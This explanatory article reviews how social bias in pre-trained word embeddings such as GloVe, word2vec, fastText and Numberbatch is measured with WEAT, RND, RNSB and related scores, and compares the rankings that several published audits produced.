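# Comparing social bias across pre-trained word embeddings: what audits of GloVe, word2vec, fastText and others have found

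## Word embeddings and how their bias is scored

A word embedding is a table that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, called a vector, learned from the contexts in which the word appears in a large body of text. Words used in similar ways end up with similar vectors, so a program can treat "physician" and "doctor" as close in meaning. Web search, document ranking and sentiment analysis (the automatic rating of text as positive or negative) have all used word embeddings. Learning good vectors takes billions of words of text, so most users download a finished table, known as a pre-trained model. The best-known pre-trained models come from the word2vec, GloVe and fastText algorithms.

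The training texts contain social stereotypes, and the vectors reproduce them. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) took the arithmetic that solves "man is to king as woman is to queen", applied it to occupations in Google's word2vec file, and got the analogy in its title. Other researchers then devised scores that reduce such tendencies to a single number, and used them to audit and rank the downloadable files. Firms still use these files, and bodies including Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a financial regulator, have examined them. Anyone choosing a file would want to know which is the least biased, and whether the training text explains the differences. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is a common source of that text.

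### How text becomes vectors

Suppose a program reads a training text (also called a corpus) and counts, for each word, how often certain other words occur within ten words of it. In an invented corpus, "nurse" occurs 8 times near "hospital" and once near "engine", "doctor" 12 times and twice, and "mechanic" once and 9 times. These pairs of counts are already vectors: (8, 1), (12, 2) and (1, 9). Drawn as arrows on paper, "nurse" and "doctor" point in almost the same direction and "mechanic" points somewhere else. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness between word vectors, is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows:

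$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Here the cosine is above 0.99 for "nurse" and "doctor" and about 0.23 for "nurse" and "mechanic". It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so it does not matter that "doctor" is the more common word.

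A co-occurrence table for a real vocabulary would need hundreds of thousands of columns, mostly filled with zeros. Embedding algorithms compress each row to a few hundred numbers, typically 300, while trying to preserve the relations between rows. This saves space and also strengthens the signal. Pilot work for the best-known bias study found much weaker associations in raw co-occurrence probabilities than in the embeddings. The 300 numbers can't be interpreted one by one, because meaning lies only in how the vectors relate to each other. Each word also gets a single vector for all its senses, so the name "Will" and the verb "will" share one in a file that ignores capitals.

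Counting how often "nurse" appears beside "male" and "female" is a misleading way to measure gender stereotypes, according to Bolukbasi and colleagues, because writers mention what is unusual. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so a direct count would associate nursing with men. But in the pre-trained word2vec embedding, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male", because the algorithm learns from all the contexts the words share, and the rest of the text about nurses resembles text about women.

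The skip-gram version of **word2vec** adjusts word vectors so that each word helps to predict its neighbours in a text, while the continuous bag-of-words version uses the neighbours to predict the word. Predicting over the whole vocabulary is slow, so a common shortcut, negative sampling, trains the model only to distinguish pairs of words that occurred together from randomly drawn pairs.

**GloVe** counts how often words occur together across the whole corpus, then fits vectors to those counts. Stanford NLP, the research group that released it, describes the aim as making the dot product of two word vectors (the sum in the numerator above) equal the logarithm of the words' probability of co-occurrence. In the group's standard example, "ice" and "steam" both occur often near "water" and seldom near "fashion", so neither of those words distinguishes them, but "solid" and "gas" do. The probability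 of a word occurring near "ice", divided by its probability of occurring near "steam", is far above 1 for "solid", far below 1 for "gas" and near 1 for "water" and "fashion". Because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, these ratios become differences between vectors. Likewise, the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she" approximately encodes how much likelier each other word is to occur near one pronoun than near the other.

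**fastText**, from Facebook, extends word2vec by learning vectors for short strings of letters and adding them up to make each word's vector. This helps with rare words, inflected forms and misspellings.

**Numberbatch** combines existing embeddings with ConceptNet, a knowledge graph that stores facts as links between terms (an oak is a tree). *ConceptNet Numberbatch*, the download page from Luminoso, the company behind the project, lists the ingredients as ConceptNet, word2vec, GloVe and a corpus of film and television subtitles processed with fastText. The builders use a variant of "retrofitting", which moves the vectors of linked terms closer together, then merge the adjusted vectors and reduce them to 300 dimensions.

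Numberbatch's makers adjusted it to reduce stereotypes before release, which matters for every ranking that includes it. According to their page, version 17.04 and all later ones counteract prejudice during the build. Robyn Speer, the lead developer, explains in ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying* (2017) that this step, first included in the April 2017 release, extends the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues to several kinds of prejudice at once. ConceptNet's note on the 2019 release acknowledges that such an adjustment does not solve the problem. A low bias score for Numberbatch partly reflects the adjustment, and it is no evidence about training texts, because Numberbatch blends vectors from Google News and Common Crawl, like those it is compared with. Speer also reports that the build checks for bias with a set of first names, some adapted from the best-known bias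 test, so a good result on those names is not wholly independent.

### The files that auditors score

An algorithm's name is not enough to identify an embedding file, because the same algorithm can be run on different texts. Stanford NLP alone offers GloVe vectors trained on several texts, and the largest of the original four had 140 times as many tokens (roughly, words) as the smallest. The table lists the files that appear most often in audits.

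| File | Algorithm | Training text | Tokens | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe 6B | GloVe | Wikipedia 2014 and Gigaword 5 (newswire) | 6 billion | 50, 100, 200 or 300 |
| GloVe Twitter 27B | GloVe | 2 billion tweets | 27 billion | 25, 50, 100 or 200 |
| GloVe 42B | GloVe | Common Crawl | 42 billion | 300 |
| GloVe 840B | GloVe | Common Crawl | 840 billion | 300 |
| word2vec Google News | word2vec | Google News articles | about 100 billion | 300 |
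| fastText wiki-news | fastText | Wikipedia 2017, a web corpus and news | 16 billion | 300 |
| fastText crawl | fastText | Common Crawl | 600 billion | 300 |

Files from the same source can differ in ways that affect an audit. GloVe 840B keeps capital letters and has vectors for 2.2 million tokens, while GloVe 42B lowercases everything and has 1.9 million. The difference in case matters when an audit uses people's names, because GloVe 42B has a single vector for "Rose" and "rose". The Google News file holds 3 million words and phrases.

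Some audits also compare these originals with a version of the Google News file from which Bolukbasi and colleagues removed gender associations. Stanford NLP added new GloVe vectors in July 2025, one set trained on 11.9 billion tokens of recent Wikipedia and newswire text and the other on 220 billion tokens of Dolma, an open collection of mostly web text. Audits published before then cover only the older files.

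### The Word Embedding Association Test

Most audits score bias with, or at least start from, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan modelled it on the Implicit Association Test in their 2017 paper *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. The Implicit Association Test is a psychological experiment in which people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. They are quicker when the pairing matches an association they already hold, such as flowers with pleasant things. WEAT uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time.

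The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs four word lists. X and Y hold the "target" words and must be the same size, while A and B hold the "attribute" words. To test the stereotype that men have careers and women have families, X consists of eight male names (such as John and Paul), Y of eight female names (such as Amy and Joan), A of career words such as "salary" and "office", and B of family words such as "home" and "wedding". The researchers took every list from an earlier psychological study. They used lists rather than single pairs of words because most words have several meanings, so one pair would give a noisy result.

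The computation starts with the association of one target word w, which is its average cosine with the words of A minus its average cosine with the words of B:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

A positive value means that w lies closer to A. Because A and B stay the same throughout a test, s(w) is enough as a short form. The test statistic S adds these associations over one target list and subtracts the total for the other:

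$$S=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}s(y)$$

To see whether a difference this large could come from an arbitrary grouping of the words, one pools X and Y, divides the pool into two equal halves in every possible way, and recomputes the statistic each time. If there are N divisions and the i-th gives the statistic S<sub>i</sub>, the p-value is the share of them that beat the real one:

$$p=\frac{\#\{i: S_i>S\}}{N}$$

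The effect size, usually written d, is the average association over X (s̄<sub>X</sub>) minus the average over Y (s̄<sub>Y</sub>), divided by σ, the standard deviation of the associations of all the target words together:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma}$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the targets are two male-typed jobs, "engineer" and "plumber", and two female-typed jobs, "nurse" and "librarian", with male words as A and female words as B. If "engineer" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the male words and 0.20 with the female words, its association is 0.10. Suppose the other associations are 0.06 for "plumber", −0.08 for "nurse" and −0.04 for "librarian".

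The male-typed jobs average 0.08 and the female-typed jobs −0.06, so the difference in means is 0.14. The test statistic uses totals, so it is 0.16 − (−0.12) = 0.28. The effect size is the difference in means divided by the sample standard deviation of all four associations. Their mean is 0.01, and they differ from it by 0.09, 0.05, −0.09 and −0.05. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0212. Dividing by three (one less than the number of words) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.084, so the effect size is 0.14 / 0.084, or 1.67.

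The example's effect size of 1.67 is on a different scale from the one on which psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the study, notes that the effect size cannot exceed 2. With only four target words and the sample standard deviation, the maximum is 1.73. The published formula does not specify which standard deviation to use. Dividing by four instead of three when calculating it would raise the example to 1.92, but with sixteen words, as in the career test, the choice changes the result by only about 3%.

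The example has too few words for a convincing p-value. Its four words can be split into two ordered pairs in six ways, which give test statistics of 0.28, 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.28. The real grouping has the largest, 0.28. No split exceeds it, so the formula gives p = 0, but a more cautious count that includes the real grouping gives p = 1/6, the lowest possible with two words per side. With eight names per side there are 12,870 possible splits, enough for very small p-values.

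If every association in the example were half as large, the difference in means would fall to 0.07 and the spread would also halve, so the effect size d would still be 1.67. The effect size therefore measures how far apart the two lists are relative to their spread, while the test statistic reflects how far apart they are in absolute terms. This means two embedding files can rank in one order by effect size and in the opposite order by test statistic.

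### Other scores

*WEFE* (Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez, 2020) puts several scores into a common notation so that one program can apply them all to the same files. Its "target" lists always represent social groups and its "attribute" lists represent traits, whereas some of the original WEAT tests use school subjects as targets and gender words as attributes. The formulas below call the group lists T₁ and T₂ and the trait list A.

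**Relative Norm Distance (RND)** came out of research on how stereotypes changed across texts from different periods. It averages the vectors of each group list and then measures how far each trait word lies from the two averages, in ordinary straight-line distance:

$$\mathrm{RND}=\sum_{x\in A}\Big(\lVert \operatorname{avg}(T_1)-x\rVert_2-\lVert \operatorname{avg}(T_2)-x\rVert_2\Big)$$

A positive total means the traits lie closer to the second group, and 0 is ideal. RND needs only one trait list, while WEAT needs two. Because RND adds signed differences, opposite tendencies cancel. For example, if "nurse" lies 0.1 nearer to the women's average and "engineer" 0.1 nearer to the men's, a list of those two words scores 0.

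**Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB)** puts the vectors to work in a small task first. Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings* (2019), objected that distances between vectors have no clear meaning for discrimination in actual software, and that scores like WEAT compare only two groups at a time. They train a simple classifier (logistic regression) on the vectors of words from a standard list of positive and negative terms. The classifier then assigns each identity term k₁ … k<sub>t</sub>, for example "Mexican", "Russian" and "Scottish", a probability f*(k) of being a negative word. Dividing each probability by their sum turns them into shares P that add up to 1, and the score is the distance of these shares from perfect equality U:

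$$P_i=\frac{f^*(k_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} f^*(k_j)},\qquad \mathrm{RNSB}=D_{KL}(P\,\Vert\,U)=\sum_{i=1}^{t}P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{1/t}$$

D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another; it is 0 when all the shares are equal. If three nationalities get probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, their shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and RNSB is about 0.06. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 give the same score, because RNSB measures how unevenly negativity is spread across the groups, regardless of how much there is. Badilla and colleagues generalised the score by allowing any two contrasting trait lists in place of the positive and negative words.

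**Direct Bias** works with a direction in the vector space. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the vectors of ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and extracted from the ten differences the single direction g that explains most of the variation among them. For a set N of words that ought to be neutral, the score is

$$\mathrm{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\left|\cos(w,g)\right|^{c}$$

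The exponent c sets how strictly the score counts bias. Any overlap with the gender direction counts as full bias when c = 0, and the score is the plain average of the overlaps when c = 1. The score uses the absolute value of the cosine, so a female-typed job cannot offset a male-typed one as it can in RND. For 327 occupations in the Google News file, the score is 0.08 at c = 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupation words lean substantially along the gender direction, but even random directions in 300 dimensions overlap by about 0.05 on average. Their stronger evidence that the leanings are stereotypes comes from American crowd workers, whose ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was correlated at 0.51 with the positions of the words between "she" and "he".

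The same direction is also used to remove bias. Hard debiasing, the method that Numberbatch's makers adapted, subtracts from each neutral word's vector the part that lies along g and rescales the rest to unit length. It then makes each neutral word equally distant from both words in pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". The neutral words then have a Direct Bias of 0 by construction, even if associations remain elsewhere in the vectors.

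Some audits also use the Embedding Coherence Test (ECT) or SemBias. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (Dev and Phillips, 2019) introduced ECT, which ranks professions by their closeness to the average male word vector and again by their closeness to the average female word vector. The score is the correlation between the two rankings, and the ideal is 1. SemBias, from 2018, is a set of multiple-choice analogies. It measures how often the word pair most like "he" and "she" is a stereotype such as "doctor" and "nurse" instead of a true gender pair such as "waiter" and "waitress".

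### The 2017 study of GloVe

Most audits build on the experiment for which Caliskan and colleagues devised WEAT. They used GloVe 840B unaltered, because they wanted to measure what real applications would contain, and chose the largest file so that it would have vectors for uncommon names. Of their ten tests, eight reproduced published Implicit Association Tests, beginning with harmless ones about flowers and insects. The other two used names from a field experiment in which researchers sent nearly 5,000 identical résumés in response to 1,300 job advertisements, and found that applicants with typically white names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with typically Black names.

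All ten tests on GloVe showed the expected association, with effect sizes between 1.06 and 1.81 and p-values below 0.02. The supplement reports the same tests on the word2vec Google News embeddings.

| Test | GloVe 840B | word2vec Google News |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments and weapons, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| White and Black names, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.58 |
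| Names from the résumé experiment, same word lists | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| Names from the résumé experiment, shorter word lists | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male and female names, career or family | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics and arts, male or female words | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science and arts, male or female words | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental and physical illness, temporary or permanent | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young and old people's names, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.21 | −0.08 |

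Nine of the ten effects were also significant in word2vec, but the association in the age test disappeared. The researchers attribute this to the much smaller Google News corpus, where less common words, especially names, occur too rarely to have stable vectors.

Caliskan and colleagues also compared GloVe with data on American society. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a word's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84. So WEAT partly measures accurate information about who does which work. They use "bias" in this broad sense and keep "stereotyped" for associations that come from harmful aspects of a culture. A bias score cannot separate the two, because "nurse" leans female in the vectors whether the cause is prejudice or the fact that most nurses are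 women.

### Whether a file is biased, and whether it is more biased than another

The 2017 study tested whether a pre-trained model contains human-like associations. The test needs only the model file, existing word lists compiled by others, and a p-value. It found such associations in GloVe 840B and nearly the same results in word2vec, so a single algorithm or corpus is unlikely to be responsible.

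These results are not enough to rank the files by bias. The p-value in WEAT comes from reshuffling words within one file, so it doesn't show whether the difference between 1.81 in GloVe and 1.89 in word2vec is more than chance. The order also varies by test, with GloVe showing the larger effect in six, word2vec in three, and a tie in one. On gender alone, word2vec scores higher for careers, GloVe scores higher for mathematics, and they tie for science. GloVe does look more biased in all three tests on race, but these tests use names, and the researchers attribute the noise in word2vec's results for names to rare words. A low score there could mean less prejudice in news articles or just poorer vectors. Later researchers examined how much such scores depend on the choice of words and whether they can be compared across files at all.

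The GloVe and word2vec files largely agree on which jobs lean female. Caliskan and colleagues found that the gender associations of occupations in the two correlate at 0.88. Bolukbasi and colleagues, using a different measure, found a correlation of 0.81 between the rank orders in the same word2vec file and a GloVe file trained on web text. These correlations don't show that the files are equally biased, because they would be just as high if every association in one file were twice the size of its counterpart in the other.

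## Audits that rank downloadable models

### Sentiment towards names and nationalities

In a 2017 tutorial for ConceptNet, Robyn Speer compared three embedding files by building the same small sentiment program on each. Speer started with GloVe 42B, one of the Common Crawl files, and a published lexicon of positive and negative words by Minqing Hu and Bing Liu. Speer trained a logistic classifier to tell positive words from negative ones by their vectors, and it correctly classified 95% of the words held out for testing. The program scores each word by the logarithm of the odds that it is positive, so zero is neutral. "Low-cost" gets 9.2 and "totalitarian" gets −10.9. A sentence's score is the average of its words' scores.

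Speer then scored sentences that express no opinion. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, compared with 1.41 for "Chinese" and 0.39 for "Mexican" in the same sentence. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23, compared with 1.40 for Heather, 0.98 for Yvette and −0.47 for Shaniqua. Because the name sentences differ in only one of their four words, the gap of 2.70 between Emily and Shaniqua means that the names themselves score about 10.8 apart, roughly the distance from neutral to "totalitarian". Adding 800 neutral words to the classifier's training examples made little difference.

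Speer measured ethnic bias by comparing the sentiment of 160 first names. The 50 typically white and 50 typically Black American names came from the lists of Caliskan and colleagues, and Speer added 30 Hispanic and 30 Arab or Muslim names. Speer used an F-statistic, which divides the variation in sentiment between the four groups by the variation within them. It would be about 1 if the groups did not differ. GloVe 42B scored 13.04, and ethnic group accounted for 21% of the variation in the names' sentiment.

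Speer suggested that Common Crawl might be to blame, since it includes many unsavoury websites, and repeated the test with word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The word2vec vectors did worse, with an F-statistic of 15.57. The April 2017 release of Numberbatch scored 3.81, and its classifier was the most accurate of the three, classifying 97.5% of test words correctly. Speer concluded that prejudice can be reduced without losing accuracy. The gap between GloVe and word2vec is small enough that a different choice of names might close it.

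Sweeney and Najafian used the same lexicon and the same kind of classifier two years later, but tested words for nationalities and religions instead of first names. They chose the terms that occur most often in Wikipedia and computed RNSB, which is 0 when a classifier assigns negative sentiment equally to the groups.

| RNSB (lower is better) | GloVe | word2vec Google News | Numberbatch |
|---|---|---|---|
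| National origin | 0.6225 | 0.1945 | 0.0102 |
| Religion | 0.3692 | 0.1026 | 0.0291 |

If all the negativity fell equally on a fraction f of the groups and none on the rest, RNSB would equal ln(1/f). GloVe's score of 0.6225 for national origin is therefore the same as if 54% of the nationalities shared all the negativity equally. The corresponding share is 82% for word2vec and 99% for Numberbatch. Within GloVe, the classifier's predictions for "Indian", "Mexican" and "Russian" were highly correlated, which Sweeney and Najafian read as a sign that software built on these embeddings could treat the three groups unfairly in similar ways.

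They describe Numberbatch's bias as an order of magnitude lower than that of the other two files. This is right for national origin, and for GloVe on religion, but word2vec's religion score is only 3.5 times Numberbatch's. They attribute the lower bias to Numberbatch's mixture of curated sources, although the makers' debiasing step is at least as likely a cause.

Both audits find the least bias in Numberbatch, but they rank word2vec and GloVe in opposite order. Word2vec has larger differences than GloVe in Speer's test on names, while GloVe's RNSB is more than three times word2vec's for both nationalities and religions. The two audits may have used different GloVe vectors, since Sweeney and Najafian do not specify which file they tested.

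### How WEFE ranks seven files on four scores

Badilla and colleagues use WEFE to rank model files, starting from a set of queries that each combine group lists with trait lists, such as words for women and men with words for science and the arts. Their case study has 25 queries (seven on gender, nine on ethnicity and nine on religion), each with two group lists and two trait lists.

The word lists come from earlier studies. Caliskan and colleagues supplied the pleasant, unpleasant, mathematics and arts words. Garg and colleagues, whose 2018 study introduced RND, supplied surnames typical of ethnic groups, words for men and women, and lists of words about intelligence, appearance, sensitivity and occupations. The religion list is from a 2019 study by Manzini and colleagues, and the positive and negative words are from the Hu and Liu lexicon.

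WEAT can use a query as it stands. RND accepts only one trait list, so WEFE splits the example above into two smaller queries, one for science and one for the arts. WEFE puts the scores in a matrix with one row per file and one column per query. It averages the absolute values in each row, so that a file that favours men in one query and women in another does not appear neutral, and ranks the files from lowest average to highest. Because ranks have no units, readers can compare the order under WEAT with the order under RNSB.

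The overall ranking uses the same averages, weighted by the number of queries. For Numberbatch, the mean WEAT statistic is 0.37 on gender, 0.46 on ethnicity and 0.96 on religion, giving an overall score of (7 × 0.37 + 9 × 0.46 + 9 × 0.96) / 25, or 0.61. The table gives each file's overall score with its rank in brackets. The last column gives its rank on the Word Embeddings Benchmark, a set of quality tests that includes word similarity and analogies. "WEAT" here means the test statistic.

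| File | WEAT | Effect size | RND | RNSB | Quality rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numberbatch 19.08 | 0.61 (2) | 0.15 (1) | 0.03 (2) | 0.04 (2) | 1 |
| fastText wiki-news | 0.68 (3) | 0.26 (3) | 0.07 (3) | 0.03 (1) | 2 |
| word2vec Google News, gender-debiased | 0.61 (1) | 0.16 (2) | 0.02 (1) | 0.09 (3) | 5 |
| GloVe Twitter, 200 dimensions | 0.71 (4) | 0.32 (4) | 0.25 (5) | 0.15 (5) | 7 |
| LexVec Common Crawl | 0.73 (5) | 0.33 (5) | 0.65 (7) | 0.23 (7) | 4 |
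| word2vec Google News | 0.82 (6) | 0.37 (6) | 0.15 (4) | 0.19 (6) | 3 |
| GloVe 6B, 300 dimensions | 0.97 (7) | 0.54 (7) | 0.26 (6) | 0.14 (4) | 6 |

Badilla and colleagues write that Numberbatch and fastText take the first two places on every score. Their figures support this only for RNSB. The gender-debiased word2vec file is first on WEAT and RND and second on effect size, and fastText is third on all three. The claim holds without the debiased file. The code on the WEFE documentation site for rerunning the case study lists only the other six files, so the claim may describe a six-file version of the comparison.

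Some of the ranks depend on very small differences in score. Numberbatch and the debiased word2vec have the same WEAT score to two decimals, and fastText and Numberbatch differ by 0.01 on RNSB. The gap between second and third on effect size is much larger, from 0.16 to 0.26, but it still counts as one place in the ranking.

LexVec, which factorises a matrix of co-occurrence data, is the only model in the study trained directly on Common Crawl. It ranks last on RND and RNSB and fifth on both versions of WEAT. The study omits both large GloVe files trained on Common Crawl, and Numberbatch, which draws on GloVe's Common Crawl vectors, ranks near the top on every score. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about Common Crawl in general.

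### Agreement between the rankings

Badilla and colleagues used Spearman correlations to check whether the four scores rank the files similarly. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. They found high correlations for gender and much lower ones for ethnicity and religion. Calculated from their published ranks, the average correlation across the six pairs of scores is 0.68 for gender, 0.46 for ethnicity and 0.27 for religion. The WEAT and RND rankings for religion tend slightly in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.25.

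Different metrics can rank the same file very differently. On ethnicity, LexVec is second on WEAT (0.47, against 0.46 for Numberbatch) and on effect size, but last on RNSB and RND, and its RND of 0.73 is nearly three times that of the next-worst file. The best choice of file for its treatment of religious groups also depends on the metric, since fastText ranks first on WEAT and RNSB, Numberbatch on effect size, and the gender-debiased word2vec on RND, despite being sixth on WEAT.

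The scores agree better on gender largely because of two files, Numberbatch and the debiased word2vec, whose makers deliberately removed gender associations. All four scores place both files among the best three. Among the other five files, the average correlation on gender falls to 0.30, slightly below the 0.35 for the same files on religion. Five files are too few for precise correlations, but the drop suggests that the scores agree on which files have been debiased for gender and agree much less on how to rank the others. The ordinary Google News file, for instance, ranks seventh for gender on WEAT but fourth on both RND and RNSB.

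In the pair of word2vec files, gender debiasing cut the WEAT statistic for gender from 0.90 to 0.16 but barely changed it for ethnicity (0.53 to 0.52) or religion (1.04 to 1.05). RND, however, fell from 0.15 to 0.03 on ethnicity and from 0.20 to 0.03 on religion, so Badilla and colleagues' remark that the differences between the two files are much less noticeable outside gender is true of WEAT but not of RND. RND depends on vector length, which hard debiasing changes, so part of this drop may have nothing to do with social groups.

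The quality ranking does not closely match the bias rankings either. Numberbatch and fastText lead on quality, which fits Speer's experience. But LexVec is fourth on quality and has the worst RND and RNSB scores, while GloVe Twitter is last on quality and in the middle on bias. The quality ranking's correlations with the four overall bias rankings are between 0.32 and 0.46. With only seven files, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. The debiased word2vec ranks two places below the original on quality, and Badilla and colleagues suggest that debiasing can harm performance on similarity and analogy tests.

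### Why two audits reverse GloVe and word2vec on the same score

Badilla and colleagues' WEFE results for religion contradict those of Sweeney and Najafian, who invented the RNSB score that both studies use. WEFE gives word2vec 0.31, the worst of its seven files, and GloVe 6B 0.10, whereas Sweeney and Najafian reported 0.10 for word2vec and 0.37 for GloVe. The order is also reversed on ethnicity, where WEFE gives word2vec 0.12 and GloVe 6B 0.07, although one study used surnames and the other nationalities, which do not test quite the same thing.

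The two audits may have used different GloVe vectors. WEFE used the file trained on Wikipedia and newswire, and Sweeney and Najafian's earlier audit could have used any of the GloVe releases. The word lists certainly differ. Sweeney and Najafian represented each religion by a single identity term and always trained the classifier on positive and negative words. WEFE averages nine queries, each comparing two lists of group words, and some of its queries use other pairs of traits instead of positive and negative.

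WEFE also changed the RNSB formula. It pools the words from all the group lists and measures how unevenly the classifier spreads negativity over the individual words. The original used one word per group, so unevenness between words was also unevenness between groups. In WEFE's version, two words for the same religion that differ in sentiment raise the score even if the religions are equal on average. For example, suppose each of two religions has two words, and the classifier gives each pair probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. Both religions average 0.4, but RNSB over the four words is about 0.13.

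The reversal more probably comes from the choice of files, words and queries than from a fault in WEFE's software. WEFE's makers reran Sweeney and Najafian's experiment for its *Previous Studies Replication* page and got very similar results, which were not identical because the program trains a new classifier on each run. Nobody has published a test that varies the files, words and queries one at a time for the two audits.

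### Fifteen files and twelve measurements

Sesari, Hort and Sarro (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Fairness of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, compared more files than any of the earlier audits. They first surveyed the literature to find the files and scores researchers used most. They searched six online libraries in June 2021 and found 37 relevant papers. The full survey found 23 bias scores, 16 of which only one study had used, and WEAT was by far the most common. In their own comparison, according to the abstract, fastText is the least biased model in 8 of 12 cases and shorter vectors are more biased.

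Of the 15 files Sesari and colleagues scored, ten are from GloVe, one is from word2vec and four are from fastText. The GloVe files include every vector length of the Twitter and Wikipedia releases and both Common Crawl files. The fastText files are two sets of word vectors, each of which Facebook released in two versions, with and without "subword" vectors for strings of letters.

The 12 cases are the columns of a single results table. Seven are WEAT tests from Caliskan and colleagues, three on race, three on gender and one on age. These columns report the absolute value of the test statistic, not the effect size. Three more come from SemBias and give the shares of answers that were true gender pairs, stereotypes or unrelated pairs. The last two are Direct Bias, computed over 320 professions, and ECT, which here uses male and female names.

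The table below shows their results for six of the files, all with 300 dimensions and without subword vectors, together with the best result among all 15. Lower scores are better except for true gender pairs and ECT.

| Measurement | GloVe 6B | GloVe 42B | GloVe 840B | word2vec | fastText wiki-news | fastText crawl | Best of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT, white and Black names (test 3) | 1.279 | 1.828 | 1.863 | 0.454 | 0.556 | 0.639 | fastText wiki-news with subwords, 0.428 |
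| WEAT, white and Black names (test 4) | 0.848 | 0.894 | 0.971 | 0.453 | 0.266 | 0.328 | fastText wiki-news with subwords, 0.142 |
| WEAT, white and Black names (test 5) | 1.069 | 0.949 | 1.112 | 0.338 | 0.224 | 0.545 | fastText wiki-news, 0.224 |
| WEAT, male and female names, career or family | 1.319 | 0.738 | 1.267 | 1.252 | 0.468 | 0.505 | fastText crawl with subwords, 0.432 |
| WEAT, mathematics and arts | 0.243 | 0.260 | 0.199 | 0.225 | 0.203 | 0.221 | GloVe Twitter, 200 dimensions, 0.035 |
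| WEAT, science and arts | 0.319 | 0.235 | 0.314 | 0.293 | 0.163 | 0.301 | GloVe Twitter, 100 dimensions, 0.004 |
| WEAT, young and old people's names | 0.212 | 0.213 | 0.354 | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.326 | fastText wiki-news with subwords, 0.026 |
| SemBias, true gender pairs | 0.786 | 0.805 | 0.830 | 0.827 | 0.920 | 0.925 | fastText crawl and wiki-news with subwords, 0.925 |
| SemBias, stereotypes | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.134 | 0.055 | 0.050 | fastText crawl, 0.050 |
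| SemBias, unrelated pairs | 0.064 | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.025 | fastText wiki-news with subwords, 0.020 |
| Direct Bias | 0.004 | 0.627 | 0.450 | 0.082 | 0.057 | 0.108 | GloVe 6B, 0.004 |
| ECT | 0.743 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.733 | 0.752 | 0.692 | GloVe Twitter, 25 dimensions, 0.965 |

FastText wins eight or nine of the columns, depending on how ECT is read. Sesari and colleagues explain that the ideal ECT is 1, as Dev and Phillips intended, but they treat low values as good when reporting their results. They therefore name the fastText crawl file, at 0.692, the least biased on this score. On the correct reading, that file is the most biased of the 15 and the smallest GloVe Twitter file is the least biased. FastText then wins eight columns, as the abstract says.

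FastText's eight wins in 12 columns are weaker evidence than they look. The three SemBias shares add up to 1, so a file that does well on one will usually do well on the others. Counting SemBias once would leave fastText with six wins in ten. The three race tests also share many of their words. "FastText" here means whichever of four files did best in each column, and the most successful single file, wiki-news with subwords, is first or joint first in five of the 12 columns.

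All four fastText files beat the 11 others on SemBias's true gender pairs and on careers and families. On race, fastText is far ahead of GloVe but only slightly ahead of word2vec, which beats three of the four fastText files on one of the three tests. The GloVe Twitter vectors are better than fastText on mathematics and science. The best Direct Bias, 0.004 for GloVe 6B, is hard to trust. It is less than a tenth of the average overlap with a random direction, which suggests that the direction used for that file did not capture gender properly.

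The fastText Common Crawl files are more biased than the wiki-news files on most measurements, while the GloVe Common Crawl files are about as biased as GloVe 6B. Without subwords, the fastText crawl file is more biased on nine of the 12 measurements, less biased on two and equal on one, counting a higher ECT as less biased. With subwords, it is more biased on ten. GloVe 42B is more biased than GloVe 6B on six measurements and less biased on six, and GloVe 840B is more biased on five and less biased on seven. Both are more biased than 6B on two of the three race tests, and 42B has the highest Direct Bias of all 15 files, but both do better than 6B on all the SemBias gender measurements of true pairs and stereotypes. In each comparison, the training texts differ in size as well as source.

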